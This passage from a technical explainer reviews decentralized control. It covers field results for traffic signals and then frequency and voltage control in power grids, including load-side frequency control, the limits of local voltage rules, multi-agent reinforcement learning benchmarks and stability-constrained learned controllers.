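| Chaoyang, Beijing | 62 junctions | Delay at main junctions down at least 15%, stops on main roads down 25.2% |
| Haidian, Beijing | 13 junctions | Speed up about 21%, congestion index down about 19% |
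| "The Hub", United States | One junction | Time spent there down about 30% |

The figures come from *Traffic-R1*, from Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口* (2026) and *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯* (2026), and from US DOT (2026). The Chaoyang system links neighbouring signals so that upstream junctions release cars in batches. The system at The Hub simulates traffic up to ten times a second and chooses among signal plans that the city allows.

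The Beijing reports mention no comparison group, so changes in traffic or season could account for part of the improvement. The field figures all measure delay, speed, stops or queues under ordinary demand, so they do not test the stability theorem. Testing it would require raising demand until a conventional plan fails, then checking whether max pressure still keeps the queues bounded.

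## Power grids: frequency and voltage control

Max pressure traffic control uses local data to keep queues bounded, but it does not minimize delay. In power grids, local data are enough to find an optimum for frequency control, but they can be insufficient even to keep voltage within safe limits. Both tasks fit the Dec-POMDP model, as Bernstein and colleagues noted of power grids in 2002.

### Why controllers act on local measurements

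The alternating current in a grid completes 50 or 60 cycles a second, and large generators set this frequency by spinning in step with one another. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the energy stored in the spinning rotors, which slow down and lower the frequency across the whole grid. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, varies from place to place. It drops along a line that carries power to customers and rises where solar panels feed power back in. Operators usually allow it to deviate up to 5% from its nominal value.

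A power shortfall needs a response within seconds, which leaves little time for a central computer. *Design and Stability of Load-Side Primary Frequency Control in Power Systems* (Zhao, Topcu and colleagues, 2013) describes three layers of control. In primary control, which takes up to a few tens of seconds, a governor on each generator raises the turbine's power when the local frequency falls. A centralized layer then restores the nominal frequency within a minute or so, and another reschedules the generators every few minutes.

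Customers' equipment can also respond, often faster than valves and turbines. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran a trial in 2006 and 2007 in which 200 household appliances cut their consumption whenever the frequency fell below 59.95 Hz. A clothes dryer, for example, switched off its heater but kept tumbling.

### Sharing a shortfall at least cost

Zhao and colleagues ask how such loads should divide a shortfall among themselves. They model the grid as a network of buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. All quantities are departures from normal operation. At bus $j$, $\omega_j$ is the change in frequency and $d_j$ the change in the load under control. $P_j$ is the disturbance, which is negative if a generator fails or other customers draw more power, and $F_{jk}$ is the change in the flow from bus $j$ to bus $k$. A bus with a generator obeys the swing equation,

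$$M_j\,\dot\omega_j=P_j-d_j-D_j\omega_j-\sum_k F_{jk}+\sum_i F_{ij}.$$

The inertia $M_j$ determines how quickly an imbalance changes the generator's speed. The damping $D_j$ covers friction and equipment such as motors, which draw less power when the frequency falls. At a bus without a generator the left side is zero, so power balances at every moment. The flow on each line changes in proportion to the difference in frequency between its ends:

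$$\dot F_{ij}=B_{ij}(\omega_i-\omega_j).$$

Let $c_j(d_j)$ be the cost to customers of changing the load by $d_j$, and let $\hat d_j=D_j\omega_j$ be the change that damping brings about without any control. The optimal load control problem is

$$\min_{d,\hat d}\;\sum_j\Big(c_j(d_j)+\frac{\hat d_j^{\,2}}{2D_j}\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\big(d_j+\hat d_j\big)=\sum_j P_j .$$

The total cost is lowest when the marginal cost is the same everywhere, because otherwise moving part of the cut from a load with a higher marginal cost to one with a lower marginal cost would reduce the total. The marginal cost of the damping term is $\hat d_j/D_j=\omega_j$. Zhao and colleagues therefore have each load choose the $d_j$ at which its own marginal cost, $c_j'(d_j)$, equals the frequency deviation it measures. If this $d_j$ is beyond the load's limit, the load stays at the limit.

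Suppose the grid loses 1 unit of power, so $\sum_j P_j=-1$. Two loads have costs $d^2/2$ and $2d^2$, so their marginal costs are $d$ and $4d$, and the total damping is 0.75. The frequency settles where

$$\omega+\frac{\omega}{4}+0.75\,\omega=-1,$$

which gives $\omega=-0.5$.

| | Rule | Change in power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load 1 | $d=\omega$ | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Load 2 | $d=\omega/4$ | −0.125 | 0.031 |
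| Damping | $\hat d=0.75\,\omega$ | −0.375 | 0.094 |
| Total | | −1 | 0.25 |

If load 1 cut 0.1 less and load 2 cut 0.1 more, their combined cost would rise from 0.156 to 0.181. If neither load responded, damping would have to absorb the whole shortfall, and the frequency would fall by 1.33 instead of 0.5.

### How the grid solves the problem by itself

The loads have no information about each other's costs, the size of the shortfall or where it occurred. They still reach the optimum because it is the grid's only equilibrium. A line's flow stops changing only when the frequencies at its two ends are equal, so at equilibrium every load has the same marginal cost. The frequency stops changing only when power balances at every bus, so the loads and the damping together cover the shortfall.

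Suppose the two loads are at opposite ends of one line, the damping is split equally between the buses, and the shortfall occurs at load 1's bus. The frequency falls there first, and load 1 cuts back. The difference in frequency then draws power along the line, which slows the generator at the other end, and load 2 cuts back too. Once the system settles, load 1's reduction covers 0.5 of the shortfall, damping at its bus covers 0.1875, and power imported along the line covers the remaining 0.3125.

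Zhao and colleagues show that these physical steps are also the steps of a primal-dual algorithm, a standard optimization method. Each bus has its own price $\nu_j$ for power, and each line has a multiplier $\pi_{ij}$ that penalizes a difference between the prices at its ends. The algorithm changes each price in proportion to the power imbalance at its bus, and each multiplier in proportion to the price difference across its line. If the step sizes are $1/M_j$ and $B_{ij}$, and frequency and line flow replace the price and the multiplier, the algorithm's equations are the swing equation and the line equation. The generators and lines carry out these updates physically, so only each load's response to its own frequency needs programming.

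To prove convergence, they follow

$$U=\tfrac12\sum_j M_j(\omega_j-\omega^*)^2+\tfrac12\sum_{(i,j)}\frac{(F_{ij}-F_{ij}^*)^2}{B_{ij}},$$

where the first sum runs over the buses with generators and the stars mark values at rest. $U$ never increases, and from any starting point the system converges to the unique optimal set of load changes.

This works for a different reason than the localized learning methods, which rely on influence fading with distance. In this grid, a lasting shortfall anywhere eventually lowers the frequency by the same amount everywhere. Local information is enough because each load needs only one fact about the rest of the grid, the common marginal cost, and can measure it at its own connection.

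### What the frequency result assumes

The proof assumes lossless lines, constant voltages and small deviations, which makes the flow equations linear. It covers a single lasting disturbance, and the model leaves out the governors. The cost functions must be strictly convex. If a cost jumped when an appliance switched off completely, loads could not in general match their marginal costs to the frequency.

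The result is also optimal only in a limited sense. Zhao and colleagues chose the cost of the damping term so that the grid's natural response minimizes it, and they point out that any frequency-based response implicitly minimizes some cost function. The result is therefore useful to customers only if each load's programmed response reflects the real inconvenience of changing that load. The problem also counts only the cost at the new resting point, while a Dec-POMDP would add up the rewards at every step on the way there. The resting frequency is still below nominal, at −0.5 in the example, so the slower central layer has to restore it.

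A more detailed simulation suggests that the simplifications do little harm. Zhao and colleagues used a 68-bus model of the New England and New York grid with nonlinear flows and line losses, and raised the demand at three buses by about 100 MW each. Thirty loads responded every quarter of a second and could together change their consumption by about 150 MW. The frequency dipped less, settled sooner and ended closer to nominal than without this response, and the total cost converged to the theoretical minimum. *Decentralized Primary Frequency Control in Power Networks* (2014) combines the control of generators and loads in one design.

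Reinforcement learning can improve the path the grid takes to its resting point. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) adds an integral term, which accumulates past deviations so that the frequency returns to nominal. A neural network at each bus maps this term to a change in power, and training reduces frequency swings and control effort. If the buses' costs meet a certain condition, the grid remains stable for any such mapping that is strictly increasing, passes through zero and does not change too abruptly. The network's weights are constrained to produce such a mapping, so training cannot produce an unstable controller.

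### Voltage depends on the whole feeder

No single number summarizes the voltages in a grid. Rooftop solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, which can also inject or absorb reactive power, the part of the power that flows back and forth in each cycle without delivering net energy. Injecting it raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. On a feeder, a line that branches out from a substation without loops, the voltages are approximately

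$$v=v_0\mathbf 1+Rp+Xq,$$

where $v_0$ is the substation's voltage, $p$ and $q$ list the active and reactive power injected at each bus, and the matrices $R$ and $X$ depend on the cables.

Under droop control, the standard local rule, an inverter absorbs reactive power when its own voltage is too high, injects it when the voltage is too low, and does neither when the voltage is near nominal. Ortmann, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Fully Distributed Peer-to-Peer Optimal Voltage Control with Minimal Model Requirements*, tested this rule on a real 400-volt feeder at the Technical University of Denmark. A battery at the far end injected 10 kW to simulate a renewable source, and two solar inverters sat between it and the substation.

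The battery's voltage rose above the 5% limit, and its inverter could not correct this even by absorbing its maximum of 8 kVAr of reactive power. The solar inverters did not help because their own voltages were not too high. One even injected reactive power for a time, which made the overvoltage at the battery worse. In the model of this feeder, an inverter's effect on the battery's voltage shrinks with distance, but distant inverters still matter. A unit of reactive power changes that voltage by 0.16 when applied at the battery, by 0.11 at the nearer solar inverter and by 0.09 at the farther one.

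This is the same difficulty as in the coin problem. A solar inverter's voltage can look normal both when the battery needs help and when it doesn't, so a rule based on that voltage alone cannot respond correctly in both cases. Cavraro, Bolognani and colleagues generalize this in *The value of communication in the voltage regulation problem*. They prove that for every rule in a large class of local rules, which includes most of those in the literature, there are situations in which the system settles at voltages outside the limits. *A Local Control Approach to Voltage Regulation in Distribution Networks* (2013) gives conditions on the network and its power flows under which local control fails.

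A little communication is enough to fix this. In the Danish test, Ortmann and colleagues let each inverter exchange numbers with its neighbours. When the battery reached its limit, it signalled the nearer solar inverter, which began to absorb reactive power. After that inverter reached its own limit of 6 kVAr, the farther one absorbed about 2 kVAr, and the battery's voltage returned to the permitted range. The inverters used no central computer, and each needed to know only its electrical distance to its neighbours. *Voltage Control Using Limited Communication* (Magnússon, Qu and colleagues, 2017) shows that a few bits between neighbours per control step can suffice.

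However, the inverters have to exchange messages faster than they change reactive power. In simulations with 30 nodes, the system settled after 51 changes of reactive power when the inverters exchanged messages until they agreed before each change. With only one exchange per change, it had not settled after 30,000 changes.

### Learned controllers on test networks

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turned voltage control into a Dec-POMDP benchmark. Each solar inverter is an agent that chooses, every three minutes, how much of its spare capacity to use for injecting or absorbing reactive power. Each inverter's capacity is 20% above its panels' peak output, so even in full sun it can inject or absorb reactive power equal to about 66% of that output.

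The agents do not see only their own states. The network operator divides the grid into regions, and all the agents in a region receive all of its measurements, with some noise. The team's reward is

$$r=-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}l_v(v_i)-0.1\,l_q,$$

where $V$ is the set of buses, $l_v$ penalizes deviations from the nominal voltage, and $l_q$ is the average amount of reactive power per inverter. The three test networks have 33, 141 and 322 buses, with 6, 22 and 38 agents. They use Portuguese consumption data and Belgian solar data.

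Wang and colleagues compared seven learning methods. The most reliable were MADDPG and MATD3, which train each agent with a critic that also receives the other agents' observations and actions. Independent PPO and MAPPO did poorly, although both had done well on StarCraft. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO's conservative updates adapt too slowly to the rapid changes in a power network. Results also depended on the shape of the voltage penalty. A penalty proportional to the deviation kept voltages within limits most often on the two smaller networks, but it also led to the highest power losses on the 141-bus network. A squared penalty worked best on the largest network.

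They then compared MADDPG with droop control and with optimal power flow, a central computation that uses an exact model and all measurements. On one of the hardest buses to control in the 33-bus network, all three kept the voltage within limits on a summer day and a winter day. MADDPG lost less power than droop control but more than the central computation. On the 322-bus network in winter, however, the MADDPG agents moved reactive power in the wrong direction, which increased the losses and the voltage deviation. Wang and colleagues concluded that the learned controllers did not significantly outperform droop control, whose settings might not have been the best available. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

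### Keeping learned controllers stable

A learned controller can do worse than waste power, because it can make the voltages oscillate. Suppose each inverter repeatedly changes its reactive power by $-k$ times its voltage deviation $\tilde v_i$. If $K$ is the diagonal matrix of these gains, then

$$\tilde v_{t+1}=(I-XK)\,\tilde v_t .$$

For a single bus with $X=1$ and $k=1.5$, a deviation of 0.02 becomes −0.01 and then 0.005, so it dies out. If a second bus has the same gain, and each bus affects the other 0.9 times as strongly as itself, deviations that both start at 0.02 go to −0.037 and then to 0.068. The two controllers are unstable together even though each is stable alone, and a common gain must stay below about 1.05 to keep the pair stable.

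*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) reports that reinforcement learning without such a constraint can produce unstable controllers. To prevent this, it limits how steeply each neural network can respond to its voltage, choosing the limits to leave the learner as much freedom as possible. In simulation, these controllers had an average cost about 18% lower than the best linear ones.

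Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, give a condition that also covers controllers that communicate. Let $\phi_i(v)$ be the reactive power that controller $i$ aims for, given the voltages it receives. The inverters move towards these targets in small steps, and the system converges to a unique resting point if the steps are small enough and

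$$\sum_i\big(\phi_i(v)-\phi_i(v')\big)(v_i-v_i')\le 0$$

for any two sets of voltages $v$ and $v'$. If every controller sees only its own voltage, each one must never aim for more reactive power when its voltage rises. With communication, one controller may break this rule if others compensate. Yuan and colleagues build the condition into the controllers by taking the negative gradient of a convex neural network, which satisfies it whatever the weights are.

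The test used a simulation of the campus grid of the University of California, San Diego, with 49 buses and 13 solar inverters. The networks were trained centrally and offline to imitate optimal power flow on data from 22 days. The costs below are for a later day and combine voltage deviations with power losses.

| Controller | Total cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 2.38 | – |
| Each inverter sees its own voltage | 0.77 | 67.5% |
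| Inverters communicate in small groups | 0.76 | 68.1% |
| Inverters communicate in large groups | 0.72 | 69.6% |
| All 13 inverters communicate | 0.70 | 70.6% |
| Optimal power flow | 0.46 | 80.8% |

Local control achieved most of the possible saving. Full communication among the inverters closed only about 23% of the remaining gap to optimal power flow. Yuan and colleagues say this is because the inverters still lacked measurements from the 36 other buses and because the stability condition rules out some better responses. They also found that the optimal action for a given voltage at a bus often varied with the rest of the network, so a controller that sees only its own voltage can at best learn the general trend.

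### Learning from one bus's own record

The controllers of Yuan and colleagues do not change after training, although the weather and demand do. Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, let each bus keep adjusting its own gain $k_i$ while the grid runs, without messages or a model of the network. The team's objective over $T$ steps is

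$$J(k)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde v_t^{\top}X^{-1}\tilde v_t+\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i k_i^2 ,$$

where the last term discourages large gains. They prove that each bus can compute its own part of the gradient exactly from its own voltage record. If $u_0,u_1,u_2,\dots$ are the deviations that bus $i$ measures at successive steps, its part is

$$\lambda_i k_i-2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u_0u_{2t-1}+u_1u_{2t-2}+\dots+u_{t-1}u_t\big).$$

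For $T=1$ the formula reduces to $\lambda_i k_i-2u_0u_1$. The product $u_0u_1$ raises the gain when the deviation keeps its sign from one step to the next, because the correction was too weak, and lowers it when the sign flips, because the controller overshot. For $T=2$ the sum is $u_0u_1+u_0u_3+u_1u_2$, so the bus needs four readings.

The network matrix disappears because the objective weights the voltages by $X^{-1}$. When bus $i$ raises its gain, the voltages change through $X$, and the weight cancels it. Over longer horizons, the proof also uses the symmetry of $X$: reactive power at bus $i$ affects bus $j$ exactly as much as the reverse. An effect that the bus would otherwise have to measure elsewhere therefore shows up later in its own voltage. As in the frequency problem, a local rule follows the global objective because the objective matches the physics of the grid. Dong and Cui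 leave to future work whether other objectives, such as economic ones, also allow a local rule.

This goes further than independent policy gradient, in which every agent needs the team's reward, because a bus can compute its share of the team's gradient without that reward. The formula is exact only if the active power stays constant and all buses hold their gains fixed over the same period, so they must agree on when to update. When active power varies, Dong and Cui prove that the voltage deviations stay bounded and that the average size of the gain changes is limited by the size of the disturbances. The problem is not convex, and they have not proved that the gains converge to the best values.

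In simulations of a 33-bus feeder over 30 days, with nonlinear power flows and readings every minute, the adaptive gains lowered the average daily cost from 1.035 with fixed gains to 0.614. They also reduced the time that voltages were outside the 5% limits from 20.77 to 0.90 minutes a day. Dong and Cui did not compare the method with optimal power flow, so how close it comes to the best possible control is unknown.

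### Stability, limits and exploration

A stable controller can still leave voltages outside their limits. In the Danish test, droop control left the battery with a persistent overvoltage, and the condition of Yuan and colleagues guarantees a resting point but does not ensure that voltages there are within limits. The proofs also assume the linear model. For the real, nonlinear equations, Yuan and colleagues can guarantee convergence only from starting points close enough to the resting point, and they have not determined how close that is.

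Exploration is also an obstacle, because a reinforcement learner's trial actions on a live feeder could push voltages high enough to damage customers' equipment. Wang and colleagues trained their agents in a simulator and limited the share of its capacity that each inverter could use. But a simulator needs a model of the network, and utilities often lack an accurate one. Dong and Cui's method avoids random trials by learning from the voltages of ordinary operation. However, it keeps the feeder stable only if every gain stays within a preset range, and the safe range depends on $X$. Someone who knows the whole feeder at least roughly therefore has to set the limits before the buses can learn on their own.
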